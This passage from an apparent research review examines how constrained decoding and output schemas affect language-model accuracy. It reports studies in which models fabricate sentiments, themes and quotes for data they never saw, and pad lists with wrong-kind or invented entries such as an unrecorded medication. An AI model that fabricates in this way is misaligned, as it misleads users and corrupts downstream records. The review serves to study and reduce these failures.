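For any single question, the importance weights determine how much exact conditioning would help. Exact conditioning is equivalent to drawing masked outputs in proportion to their weights, so its accuracy is the share of the total weight that belongs to correct outputs. It follows that

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with exact conditioning}}{\text{accuracy with masking}} = \frac{\text{average weight of correct masked outputs}}{\text{average weight of all masked outputs}}$$

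In the *Jane Eyre* example, "Charlotte Brontë" has a weight of 1 and the average weight is 0.45. Its weight is 2.2 times the average, which raises accuracy from 44 to 98 percent.

A better sampler therefore helps only if correct outputs have higher weights than incorrect ones. If all the weights are equal, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes. If the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability among the permitted ones, the ratio is below 1 and exact conditioning lowers accuracy.

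The weights differ most when the model gives a high probability to an opening but the constraint forbids nearly all of its natural endings. In the PyTorch example from Li and colleagues, the wrong function `matrix_power` has a weight of about 0.003 and the right one about 0.95. Long lists of names carry the same risk because many names share a first word or syllable. This may be why beam search, which can abandon a bad opening, raised the score for finding names so much in *GrammarRL*. The improvement wasn't confined to the smallest model, as the score also rose from 0.752 to 0.857 with 8 billion parameters.

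Blocked probability does less harm when it is spread evenly across the valid answers. On one programming problem, Parys and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 gave 36 percent of its probability to two forbidden ways of starting the answer. Every valid answer passes through that first step, so the loss doesn't change their relative odds. Later in the answer, the model typically gave 2 to 8 percent to forbidden tokens. An answer with ten steps that each lose 5 percent has 0.6 times the weight of one that loses nothing. This shifts the odds, but by far less than the several-hundredfold difference in the PyTorch example.

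When a model already follows a loose grammar, there is almost nothing to correct. Loula and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters wrote grammatical Python so reliably that they didn't use a grammar for their data-science problems. Accuracy still rose from 21.3 to 40.7 percent when they ran the unfinished code, discarded drafts that crashed, and resampled.

The amount of bias is hard to guess from the type of task. Özgü and colleagues measured how far masking was from the exact distribution on 14 closely related grammars with the same model, and the KL divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.522. On four Spider questions, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.418. They didn't score correctness. Given this variation, a gain of 5 points on Spider may be an average over many questions where the sampler hardly matters and a few where masking does very badly.

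### What these tests count as correct

A SQL query counts as correct if it retrieves the requested data, so a query for a stadium's capacity still counts as correct when the database lists the wrong number. The other scores also measure technical success, such as whether a program passes its tests or a molecule belongs to the right class.

None of these studies compares exact and masked sampling on factual questions, such as who wrote *Jane Eyre*, or counts how often models make things up under each method. The TensorFlow test comes closest, since whether a function with a given name exists is a matter of fact. The models named the wrong function far more often with masking than with AdapTrack, but the list of permitted names prevented them from inventing one under either method.

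The name-finding task comes closest to testing for fabrication, because an invented name lowers the F1 score. But a missed name lowers it too, so we can't tell from the score alone which kind of error changed. The Spider questions and programming problems all have answers, so a model never gets credit for declining to answer.

Sampler bias could well matter more for facts stated in prose than for code. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may cause less distortion in their technical tasks than other researchers have seen in constrained natural language. A direct test would take little compute if the list of permitted answers were short, because software could score every answer and check what each sampler would return against the truth.

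## Asking for a format compared with enforcing it

The early experiments on structured output changed the prompt and the decoder together. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that models solved fewer problems when they had to reason inside a JSON object than when they could reason in prose. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and one that gave the model a few names and asked for the last letter of each, joined together. dottxt, the company behind the open-source tool Outlines, replied the same year in *Say What You Mean*. It argued that the comparison was unfair because the prompts for the two conditions didn't match, an objection that Nguyen and colleagues list among the competing explanations. dottxt has a commercial interest in constrained decoding, but the objection is sound in principle, because a difference in scores is poor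 evidence about JSON if one prompt explains the task better than the other.

### The same prompt with the mask off and on

Lee and colleagues put each question to a model in three ways:

- **Free text:** the prompt contains only the task.
- **Requested format:** the prompt also shows the grammar and some worked examples, but the model writes without a mask.
- **Enforced format:** the prompt is the same as for the requested format, and the mask is on.

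Asking for the format causes the drop from free text to the requested format, and adding the mask causes the further drop to the enforced format. The comparison omits using the mask without mentioning the format in the prompt, because that combination produced incoherent output.

The researchers tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems; GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions; and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about who owns what. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format had a reasoning section followed by an answer section, so the model could always work through the problem before answering. A right answer counted as correct even if the format was broken.

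With the grammar and examples in the prompt, the request cost 3.9 percentage points on average and the mask a further 1.6. There were 72 combinations of model, task and format, and 39 of them showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those 39, the effect was there before the mask came on. The averages over all versions of the prompt look much the same:

| | Free text | Requested | Enforced |
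|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Valid format | not applicable | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The mask greatly increased the share of valid outputs but barely changed the share of right answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a better sampler could recover only a small part of the loss. They are probably right, but they didn't run such a sampler, and the 1.6 points are not a strict limit on what it could recover. Exact conditioning is equivalent to repeating the request until a valid reply appears, so it would produce a higher share of right answers than just asking for the format if valid replies were right more often than invalid ones.

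Losses were larger than the overall average for JSON on MATH-500. The reported figures for the six models average to a loss of 6.6 points from the request and another 4.3 from the mask. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points from the request and another 10.9 from the mask.

Answer length is the main clue to why a request for JSON makes a model worse at math. Across about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71 percent of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, typically by 162 tokens. Correct free-text answers were most likely to become wrong when the format shortened or lengthened the output the most, and at those extremes more than 40 percent of them did. The pattern was nearly identical with and without the mask, so the request itself apparently leads the model to cut its working short. Adding examples or a schema description to the prompt didn't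 remove most of the loss.

Some of the apparent loss comes from how the answers were scored. Lee and colleagues first checked the math answers with a program, which rejected "10%" where the answer key had "10", and "864" where the key had "864 in²". Such mismatches were more common in formatted answers than in free text. When Lee and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, the average loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

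### Closed models

Lee and colleagues also tested four models available only through their makers' services. GPT-5 nano, the oldest, lost 5.2 points on average when asked for the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. Most of the gain for Grok and GPT-5.4 nano came from the logic puzzles, where a compulsory reasoning section seems to have made the models work through the clues more reliably. Enforcing JSON didn't lower the average scores of Claude, Grok or GPT-5.4 nano either.

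GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when other formats were enforced. Its score on MATH-500 fell by 59 points with the XML mask on, although asking for XML had lowered it by less than 3. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. With the same XML prompt, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output in JSON only.

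Nobody outside these companies knows why the newer models handle JSON so well. It is also harder to separate asking for a format from enforcing it with a mask in a closed model, because the service may change the prompt when a developer turns enforcement on, as Anthropic's does.

### Experiments that blame the mask

Two other groups ran the same three-way comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used 200 GSM8K problems and five random seeds. Asking for JSON raised the scores of two of the three models, while the mask lowered the scores of all three, in one case by a quarter of the total. Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH-500. Asking for the format lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and the mask lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

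| Comparison | Cost of the request, in points | Further cost of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, all tasks and formats | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, JSON on MATH-500 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Reddy and colleagues, JSON on MATH-500 | 3.1 | 19.7 |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B on GSM8K | −4.2 (a gain) | 1.2 |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K | −5.7 (a gain) | 4.4 |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 3.4 | 25.3 |

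Verma's conclusion that the accuracy loss comes from the decoder rests mostly on the Llama result. The gpt-oss difference of 1.2 points is two or three answers out of 200, and Verma treats it as noisy. Llama's difference of 25.3 points is about 50 answers, far too many to be chance.

Llama does not always score this low under a mask, though. Reddy and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with an enforced JSON schema, and it got 80.9 percent right, compared with 55.2 percent in Verma's experiment. Their schema had a list of steps before the answer. Verma's schema probably left room for working too, because Qwen3-8B scored 93.9 percent with the same schema and the mask on, which would be remarkable for a model of that size without writing out any steps. Llama may have used that room poorly, or it may have fallen into the kind of loop that masks sometimes cause.

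In Verma's first attempt, a model setting produced a false result. Qwen3-8B's "thinking" mode was on, so it wrote long chains of reasoning and hit the length limit before reaching an answer. It scored only 27.2 percent in free text, though it normally gets about 92 percent of these problems right. As a result, asking for a format appeared to lower accuracy by 27 points, but this effect disappeared when Verma turned thinking off.

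The effect also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B too, on MATH-500. Asking for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 6.5. On the easier GSM8K problems, Verma found that the request raised the score and the mask barely lowered it. Competition problems need longer working, so a model that shortens its working can lose more accuracy on them.

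### What counts as a right answer

The results from Lee's group and Reddy's group conflict most sharply, because both groups used JSON on the same 500 problems. The choice of models may explain the difference, since Reddy's group used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which are a generation older than most of the models Lee's group used. But the figures from Reddy's group suggest another explanation, that their models often ignored the request for JSON.

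The largest model that Reddy and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-14B, got 70.8 percent of answers right when the prompt described the schema and the mask was off. With a prompt of this kind, 47.0 percent of its answers were both right and in valid JSON. If both figures come from the same prompt, as seems likely, about 24 in every hundred replies were right but broke the format. The format didn't lower accuracy on those replies because the model didn't follow it. With the mask on, the model had to follow the format every time, and it got 47.6 percent right.

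The mask lowered this model's score by 23 points if right answers in broken JSON count as right, but did not lower it if they count as wrong. The other five models follow the same pattern, and their scores under the stricter rule, which counts broken JSON as wrong, change by between −0.4 and +3.4 points when the mask is applied.

Neither score alone is enough to judge truthfulness. With or without the mask, a program that reads these outputs receives about 47 right answers per hundred. Without the mask, at most 29 of the rest are wrong answers, and the others are replies the program can't read. With the mask, nearly all the remaining 52 are wrong answers in valid JSON, so the program can't detect that they are wrong.

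Poor compliance can't be the whole explanation. In Lee and colleagues' tests, too, nearly half of the outputs broke the format when the models were only asked to follow it, yet forcing them to comply reduced their performance only slightly. Lee and colleagues suggest that trying to follow the format had already hurt the models' performance, even when they failed to follow it.

Mathematical notation may also play a part, though nobody seems to have tested this. Answers to competition problems often contain LaTeX commands such as `\sqrt`, but JSON gives the backslash a special meaning inside text, so a model has to write `\\sqrt`. If it writes only one backslash, as it would in prose, the mask has to block the "s" and force some other continuation. `\frac` is worse because `\f` is JSON's code for a form feed, so the mask allows it and the program that reads the output gets a form feed followed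 by "rac". This would be ordinary sampler bias. It would affect MATH-500 but not GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers, and a lenient judge like the one Lee and colleagues used might accept some of the damaged answers.

### Matched prompts and tighter constraints

Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee's group about the cause. They tested ten models on GSM8K, the original last-letter task, a harder version of that task with eight names, and the 2026 AIME competition. In each comparison, they used the same prompt and expected format with the mask off and on. The average score was always the same or higher with the mask on, which fits their theorem that masking never makes a permitted answer less likely.

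The largest gains come from strict scoring, which counts a reply as wrong if it isn't in the exact format. Gemma2-9B scored zero on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7 percent when the mask enforced it. Without the mask, only 0.2 percent of its replies were in the exact format. Developers can therefore use the comparison to estimate results for a program that rejects malformed replies, but it can't show whether the mask changes the answers themselves.

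A more informative test builds information about the answer into the constraint. A pure format constraint lets the answer field hold any text. A validity constraint, as Nguyen and colleagues call it, also restricts the kind of answer, for example to exactly four letters when there are four names. In one case, a model had to join the last letters of Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy. It listed them correctly as a, a, d and y, but then answered "aaday". With the four-letter rule enforced, it answered "aady".

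When Llama3-8B reasoned in prose and then gave its answer in JSON, it got 53.6 percent of the last-letter questions right. Enforcing the JSON format alone did not change the score. Also requiring the answer to have four letters raised it to 71.0 percent, the largest gain of this kind in the study. The length rule catches slips between the reasoning and the answer. It would not correct a model that had already picked the wrong letters, and the mistake would be harder to notice because the answer would have the right length.

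The same group also tested masks on film review classification, where the prompt asked for exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". With a mask that allowed only those two words, three of the four models scored the same as without it, and the fourth gained 0.2 points. When the mask instead contradicted the prompt by banning both words and allowing substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The models could still express the right judgment, since each side had five words available, but they often chose one from the wrong side. The experiment is small, but it completely isolates the effect of the mask and shows that accuracy can drop when the decoder enforces something other than what the prompt requested.

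These results suggest that a mask does little damage to answers when the model would have written what the mask allows anyway. It does more damage when the prompt asks for a different format, when the model would not otherwise have followed the requested format, or when the notation of the answer conflicts with the format.

### Which models suffer

A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared the two kinds across 11 models. Constrained decoding often made the base models' outputs more precise, but it frequently hurt the instruction-tuned models on text-generation tasks, though not on classification.

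Schall and de Melo's analysis of the token probabilities suggests that this happens because instruction-tuned models strongly favor conversational prose, and the constraint forces them into structured alternatives to which they assign lower probability. Base models don't favor prose in this way and tend to ramble, so a constraint that makes them stop after the answer helps. Schall and de Melo also found that additional worked examples helped models more with a constraint than without one. The difference between base and tuned models doesn't explain why Verma and Lee's group disagree, because both tested instruction-tuned models, but it may explain why newer closed models do well. If tuning can create a tendency to answer in prose, further tuning on structured output can presumably remove it.

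Models that reason in writing before they answer are a special case. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to find and label medical terms in Japanese case reports, using the same prompt with and without an enforced schema. For seven of the models, enforcement changed the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.014 in either direction. Picking terms out of a sentence takes little step-by-step reasoning, so the format had little reasoning to cut short.

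The other two models normally write out their reasoning before answering. One of them, LLM-jp-4-32B, scored 0.150 without the mask and exactly zero with it, because the schema applied to the whole output and left no room for reasoning. When Han and colleagues let it reason freely and applied the schema only to the final answer, its score rose to 0.172. This second run allowed 900 extra tokens for the answer, which may explain the small improvement over the unconstrained score but is unlikely to explain the recovery from zero.

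### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps helps it solve hard problems because it can use the results of earlier computation in later steps. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room for reasoning, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. A format that leaves out the intermediate steps, or makes the model shorten them, leaves it less able to solve hard problems.

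The remedy is to let the model finish its reasoning before the format matters. Developers have several ways to do this:

- In two-pass generation, the model first answers in free text, with no mention of a format. A second call gives it that answer and asks it to fill in the form.
- A model with a thinking mode reasons in a hidden scratchpad and then writes the formatted answer in the same call.
- In a single pass without a thinking mode, the model reasons in prose until it would normally stop. The software then turns on the mask and has the model write its answer in JSON. Nguyen and colleagues use this method and call it InWriting.

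Lee and colleagues compared using two passes and thinking first with writing the formatted answer directly. Two passes significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and reduced it in 2. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. With thinking on, formatted answers were nearly as accurate as free-text ones, and no open-weight model lost more than 3 points on average on any of the three sets of questions. The prompt still asked for the format, but fewer than about 3 percent of the sentences in the scratchpad mentioned it, and the models thought for about as long as they did before free-text answers.

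In several cases, two passes did better than free text alone. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 7 points on the science questions. Formatting can't add knowledge, but the second call repeats the question, so the model may have used it to reconsider its answer or to choose one where its first reply was vague.

InWriting makes the most difference for small models. On the last-letter task, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8 percent when it had to reason inside an enforced JSON object and 65.2 percent when it reasoned in prose and the mask applied only to the answer. Both conditions put the same constraint on the answer. Llama3-8B's score rose from 2.0 to 71.0 percent, while Qwen3-8B's fell slightly, from 79.6 to 76.4 percent. InWriting adds fewer than 15 tokens, while Lee and colleagues estimate that using two passes roughly doubles the number of tokens.

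### Formatting from a draft

Reddy and colleagues developed a version of two-pass generation called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model writes an unconstrained draft, which the software puts into the context for a second pass with the mask on. They attribute the benefit to an increase in feasible mass, the probability the model gives to tokens the mask allows. In their account, this increases because a JSON object is a natural thing to write after a complete draft. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the average feasible mass rose from 0.80 to 0.92.

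Accuracy improved for all six models on all four of their sets of problems. Averaged over everything, it went from 32.9 to 43.5 percent.

| Model | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft first | MATH-500, mask only | MATH-500, draft first | MATH-500, the draft itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% | 45.6% |
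| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% | 76.0% |

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the higher feasible mass. Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between feasible mass and correctness across drafts, but a clear, complete draft would increase both. The simpler explanation is that the model has already solved the problem when it starts writing the JSON and only has to copy the result.

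The method also uses more tokens, so they ran a comparison with equal token totals, half for the draft and half for the form. The draft still helped, but less. With 600 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only from 14.0 to 17.4 percent, a small part of the gain in the table. Evidently 300 tokens were too few for its draft. Using the extra tokens for repeated attempts under the mask worked less well. On GSM8K, the most common of 13 masked answers was right 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 78 percent for a single answer written from a draft. The method added little running time when the software handled many questions together, about 13 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

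The last column of the table shows how much accuracy is lost in the second pass. For Qwen2.5-14B, 76.0 percent of the drafts were correct, but only 58.6 percent of the finished forms were. In the four models where Reddy and colleagues traced individual answers, between 16 and 27 percent of the correct drafts became incorrect forms, while an incorrect draft led to a correct form at most 3.3 percent of the time.

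These errors are especially awkward because the model wrote the right answer in its draft, but the database received a different one. Lee and colleagues saw no such loss on average with their newer models, so better models may copy more reliably. A validity constraint would catch some of these slips, as it did with "aady". A developer who has neither a better model nor such a constraint can store the draft next to the form so that someone can check one against the other.

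## Fabrication when the schema has no room for a missing answer

Real forms, unlike math problems and database queries, often have fields that can't be filled from the input. For example, a support call may have no transcript. Two studies from 2026 measured what models write in such cases. Usman gave models inputs that contain no answer, while *Padding to k* used real documents with some of the requested items but too few to fill the list.

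### Questions that nobody could answer

Usman's main test uses 40 social-media posts on subjects such as health, finance and parenting. Each post shows engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting. It has no way to know, so any specific description is a fabrication. A program can therefore score the JSON outputs by checking whether they contain specific values. A smaller test uses 20 customer-support tickets. Each ticket lists details such as call length and the customer's plan, but in place of the customer's words it has only a note that the call has no transcript.

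Thirteen models answered the same question about the same input in three formats:

- **Free text:** two to four sentences of prose.
- **JSON with an escape value:** every field lets the model decline, with `insufficient_evidence` in fixed-choice fields and `null` in the others.
- **JSON with required fields:** the model has to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

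The schemas were only part of the prompt in this test, so a model could still break the format. For the social-media posts, the models fabricated at these rates:

| Model | Free text | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models, average | 91% | 94% | 100% |

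GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. In free text, it fabricated once in 40 trials and otherwise reported that it had no reply data. With required fields, it fabricated all 40 times, for example calling opinion "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given. With an escape value in every field, it never fabricated. On the support tickets, it fabricated in 100 percent of trials with required fields and in none with the other two formats.

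The open-weight models are much weaker evidence that required fields cause fabrication, because they already fabricated in 91 percent of free-text trials, leaving room for an increase of only 9 points. Two of the nine fabricated somewhat less than the others in free text but clearly more in JSON, even with an escape value that let them decline. Gemma 4 e4B went from 65 to 92 percent and Mistral 7B from 82 to 100 percent. Usman writes that all nine ignored the escape value, but the largest, Gemma 4 26B, fabricated less with it (60 percent) than in free text (88 percent).

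The samples are small, but the GPT-5.5 result is too large to be chance. With 40 trials per format, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the fabrication rate are 0 to 13 percent for free text and 91 to 100 percent for required fields. A language model scored the free-text answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93 percent of the time, so scoring errors can't explain the difference either. A bigger uncertainty comes from the coding tools Usman used to reach the commercial models. These tools, built by the models' makers, may add hidden instructions. Such instructions could make the effect look larger if they require strict adherence to output formats, although Usman argues that they would only make it look smaller.

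### Fixed choices and free text

When the fields are required, the sentiment list has no option for missing evidence, so every valid output contains a fabrication. A score of 100 percent therefore means that the model always followed the format, not that it invented something in every field.

In the support-ticket trials, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer all 20 times, but it invented complaints in only 3 trials and never invented a quote. Instead, it wrote a disclaimer such as "no quote available" in the quote field, which it could do because that field accepts any text. It couldn't do this in the sentiment field, which accepts only a fixed set of choices. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard.

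The disclaimer may not help people who use the data. If a company's dashboard counts frustrated customers, it uses only the sentiment field, so people looking at the chart won't see the disclaimer in the next field.

GPT-5.5 had some basis for calling a customer "frustrated", since the ticket had high priority and the customer had already been in touch three times. That is weak evidence of frustration, so the label is closer to a guess than to an invented quote. In prose, the model could have written "probably frustrated, given three earlier contacts", but the field presents the guess as a fact.

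Usman's proposed fix takes one line of schema, since an escape value is just one more entry in the list:

```json
"customer_sentiment": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated", "insufficient_evidence"]
}
```

"Neutral" is not a substitute for the last entry, because it makes a claim about the customer's mood.

### With the decoder enforcing the schema

Usman also ran five of the open-weight models (3 to 14 billion parameters) on the social-media posts, using a decoder that enforced the schema. Without escape values, the models fabricated in 98 to 100 percent of trials. When the grammar allowed `insufficient_evidence` and `null`, all five still fabricated in every trial.

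Each model had 40 trials in which it could decline to answer a field by using an escape value. No model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. The models used it 12 times in total, always in the field for how controversial the post was, and 9 of the 12 came from Qwen2.5 7B. In a typical case, the model called the sentiment positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote, and then reported insufficient evidence of controversy.

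Usman concludes that the models use the escape value only where they can do so without giving up an answer. That claim about motive rests on 12 outputs, most of them from a single model. The finding that they hardly used the value is better supported, and the sampler didn't cause this. Masking never lowers the probability of a permitted entry at a given point in the text, and with no mask the same five models still fabricated in 98 to 100 percent of trials when they could decline. In prose, they had done so in 82 to 100 percent. These models describe reactions they can't see, whatever the format, so adding an honest option to the form doesn't help.

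Enforcement could matter more for models that would otherwise leave a gap. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on extracting data from PDFs. They distinguish omission, where the model leaves out a value that is in the document, from hallucination, where it supplies one that is not. They suggest that a model without a mask can skip a difficult field or write null, while a mask forces it to complete every mandatory field. This is plausible, but they didn't compare hallucination counts with and without enforcement.

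### Models that refuse to fill in the form

Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 55 percent of free-text trials but in none of the 40 trials with required fields. It refused in all 40 and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Requiring the fields therefore made this model more truthful, perhaps because asking for a quote makes it obvious that there is nothing to quote. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in 7.

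All three Claude models refused to invent anything about the support tickets, including Sonnet 4.6, which had fabricated reactions to 90 percent of the social-media posts. Usman suggests that training may discourage inventing one person's words more than characterizing a crowd, or that the ticket form may make the problem more obvious because it asks for a verbatim quote. When the tickets included a transcript, the Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models had refused because the evidence was missing.

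A refusal written in prose causes an error in a program that needs JSON. For the tickets, Opus returned JSON with a structure of its own, containing a status of `insufficient_data` and a reason. That still doesn't match the schema, but a program can at least read it. Of all the models and formats Usman tested, only GPT-5.5 with an escape value produced neither fabrications nor broken output.

A developer who sees these failures may make the software retry until it gets valid JSON. This is rejection sampling, and here it discards honest refusals until the model fabricates something. Enforcing the schema would also stop the model from replying in prose. Usman didn't run the commercial models with enforcement, so it isn't clear what Haiku would write if it couldn't refuse.

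Usman concludes that training, rather than size, determines whether a model resists. Size was a poor guide among the Claude models, since the smallest and largest refused and the middle one didn't. These results don't establish the cause, because Anthropic trained all three models and Usman had no information about how. Anthropic has since released newer versions of all three, which may behave differently.

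### Lists that must reach a minimum length

A schema can also require a list to have a certain number of entries. In an example from *Padding to k*, an email contains one request, for an estimate of how much time the recipient will spend on a project. The prompt asked Qwen3.5-9B to list all the requests and included a schema that required at least three. The model listed the actual request, a sentence explaining that the accountants know the figure will be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan".

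The study uses 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements, medical case reports and passages from novels, each with between zero and six true items. Human annotators had already marked the items, and the researchers cleaned up the lists. They registered their main comparisons before the full run, so they couldn't choose the most striking ones afterwards. Eight open-weight models had to list at least one, three or five items.

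The central comparison covers documents with fewer true items than the required minimum of three or five. A list counts as padded if, after excluding repeats and placeholders such as "N/A", it has more entries than the document has true items.

| Condition | Padded lists |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum in the prompt, not enforced | 55.4% |
| Same prompt, minimum enforced | 90.1% |

Asking for a minimum adds about 21 percentage points, and enforcing it adds another 35. On math problems, however, Lee and colleagues found that asking for the format did more harm than enforcing it. The difference makes sense because their format left room for any answer, while an enforced minimum of three items rules out a list with only one.

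About a third of the lists were too long even without a minimum, because the models often misidentify other text as the requested items. To exclude these errors, the researchers looked at documents where a model had returned exactly the right number of entries without a minimum. Adding a minimum to the prompt caused padding in 35.2 percent of these cases. A maximum of the same size caused it in only 5.0 percent, so the problem isn't simply having a number in the schema. A minimum didn't lengthen lists from documents that already had enough items.

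The effect varies between models. Gemma 4 31B was the most accurate without a minimum, padding 14.4 percent of its lists, but it padded 62.5 percent when the prompt set one. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often returned unreadable output, which counts as an empty list. Without that model, the average share of padded lists rises from 35.0 to 59.8 percent. Six larger open-weight models on hosted services also wrote longer lists when the prompt set a minimum. The study did not include closed models such as GPT-5.5, which may pad less.

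It is debatable whether padding is a failure. The instruction to list all the requests conflicts with a schema that requires three when the document contains fewer, and a model that returns three entries has obeyed the schema. The researchers side with the instruction because it concerns the document at hand, while a developer writes the schema before seeing any document. Even if the model was right to obey the schema, the database records "Thanks, Alan" as a request.

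### Real text in the wrong place

Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, but of the wrong kind. When the minimum appeared only in the prompt, 62.9 percent of the extra entries were wrong-kind text, 29.5 percent were inventions, and most of the rest were true items split in two. When the minimum was enforced, the share of wrong-kind text rose to 79.6 percent and the share of inventions fell to 9.9 percent. A program sorted the entries, and it was right about wrong-kind text 85 percent of the time but about inventions only 69 percent of the time.

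Given a receipt for a single product, Qwen3.5-9B listed the product, "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" as the items purchased. Ministral 3 14B had to list a patient's medications from a case report that named three. It listed those three plus a contrast agent and a sedative for procedures the patient might have had, each marked "(if applicable)".

The contrast agent is a fabrication in the strict sense, because the report contains no evidence that the patient received it. "GRAND TOTAL" does appear on the receipt, but it isn't something the customer bought. Both entries are unfaithful to the source, but the second is harder to detect because its text is real.

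A common safeguard is to check that each extracted entry occurs in the source document. This works well against invented entries, only 0.6 percent of which passed. But 46.6 percent of all extra entries passed when the minimum number of entries was in the prompt, and 65.6 percent passed when the decoder enforced it. Enforcement thus makes padding more common and harder to catch. The check also rejected about a fifth of the correct entries, and allowing for small differences in wording barely changed that.

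### What each remedy gains and loses

The obvious remedy is to remove the minimum. A developer can also replace it with a maximum, either in the schema or by writing "up to five" in the instruction. If the minimum has to stay, the developer can tell the model that a shorter list is fine or offer "N/A" as an entry. The table compares these options, averaged across the eight models. The F1 score, which falls when entries are wrong or missing, covers all the documents, including those with enough items.

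| Condition | Padded lists | True items missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 17.0% | 0.53 |
| Minimum in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.2% | 0.49 |
| Minimum in the prompt, "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 24.3% | 0.56 |
| Maximum in the prompt | 35.7% | 20.9% | 0.56 |
| "Up to" a number in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% | 0.50 |
| Enforced minimum, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% | 0.59 |

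Nearly every remedy that reduces padding also makes the models miss more true items. The enforced minimum misses the fewest because a model that has to keep writing eventually includes items it would otherwise have overlooked. Keeping the minimum can be a good choice if someone reviews the list afterwards, since a reviewer can delete a wrong entry more easily than find a missing one, but it is a bad choice if the list goes straight into a patient's record.

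Telling models that they may list fewer items removes the effect of the minimum on average, but four of the hosted models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3.2, still wrote longer lists than they did without a minimum.

The effect of allowing "N/A" also varies widely between models. It cut the share of padded lists from 85.6 to 29.9 percent for Gemma 4 31B, which missed only slightly more true items. For Ministral 3 14B, the share of padded lists fell further, from 97.2 to 24.3 percent, but the share of true items it missed tripled to 29.4 percent, apparently because it wrote "N/A" in their place. Qwen3.5-0.8B barely used the option and still padded 89.6 percent of its lists.

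Real schemas rarely set minimums as high as three. In a collection of 9,542 real-world schemas, 7.7 percent require at least one entry in a list of strings or objects, and only 0.3 percent require two or more. Even a minimum of one means that the list can never be empty. On the 105 documents with no true items, the models still listed something 34.9 percent of the time without a minimum. The rate rose to 42.3 percent when the prompt set a minimum of one and to 82.4 percent when the decoder enforced it. Allowing "N/A" lowered the rate to 30.0 percent, so the escape value works much better in this common case than with longer lists.

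Sending a short list back to the model makes padding much more common. Some software libraries do this automatically, returning any reply that breaks the schema along with the error message. Among the short lists that each model had to redo, the padded share rose from 10.0 to 69.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.0 to 78.3 percent for Kimi K3. The error message repeats the demand for more entries, so the model pads even lists that were short because the document was short.

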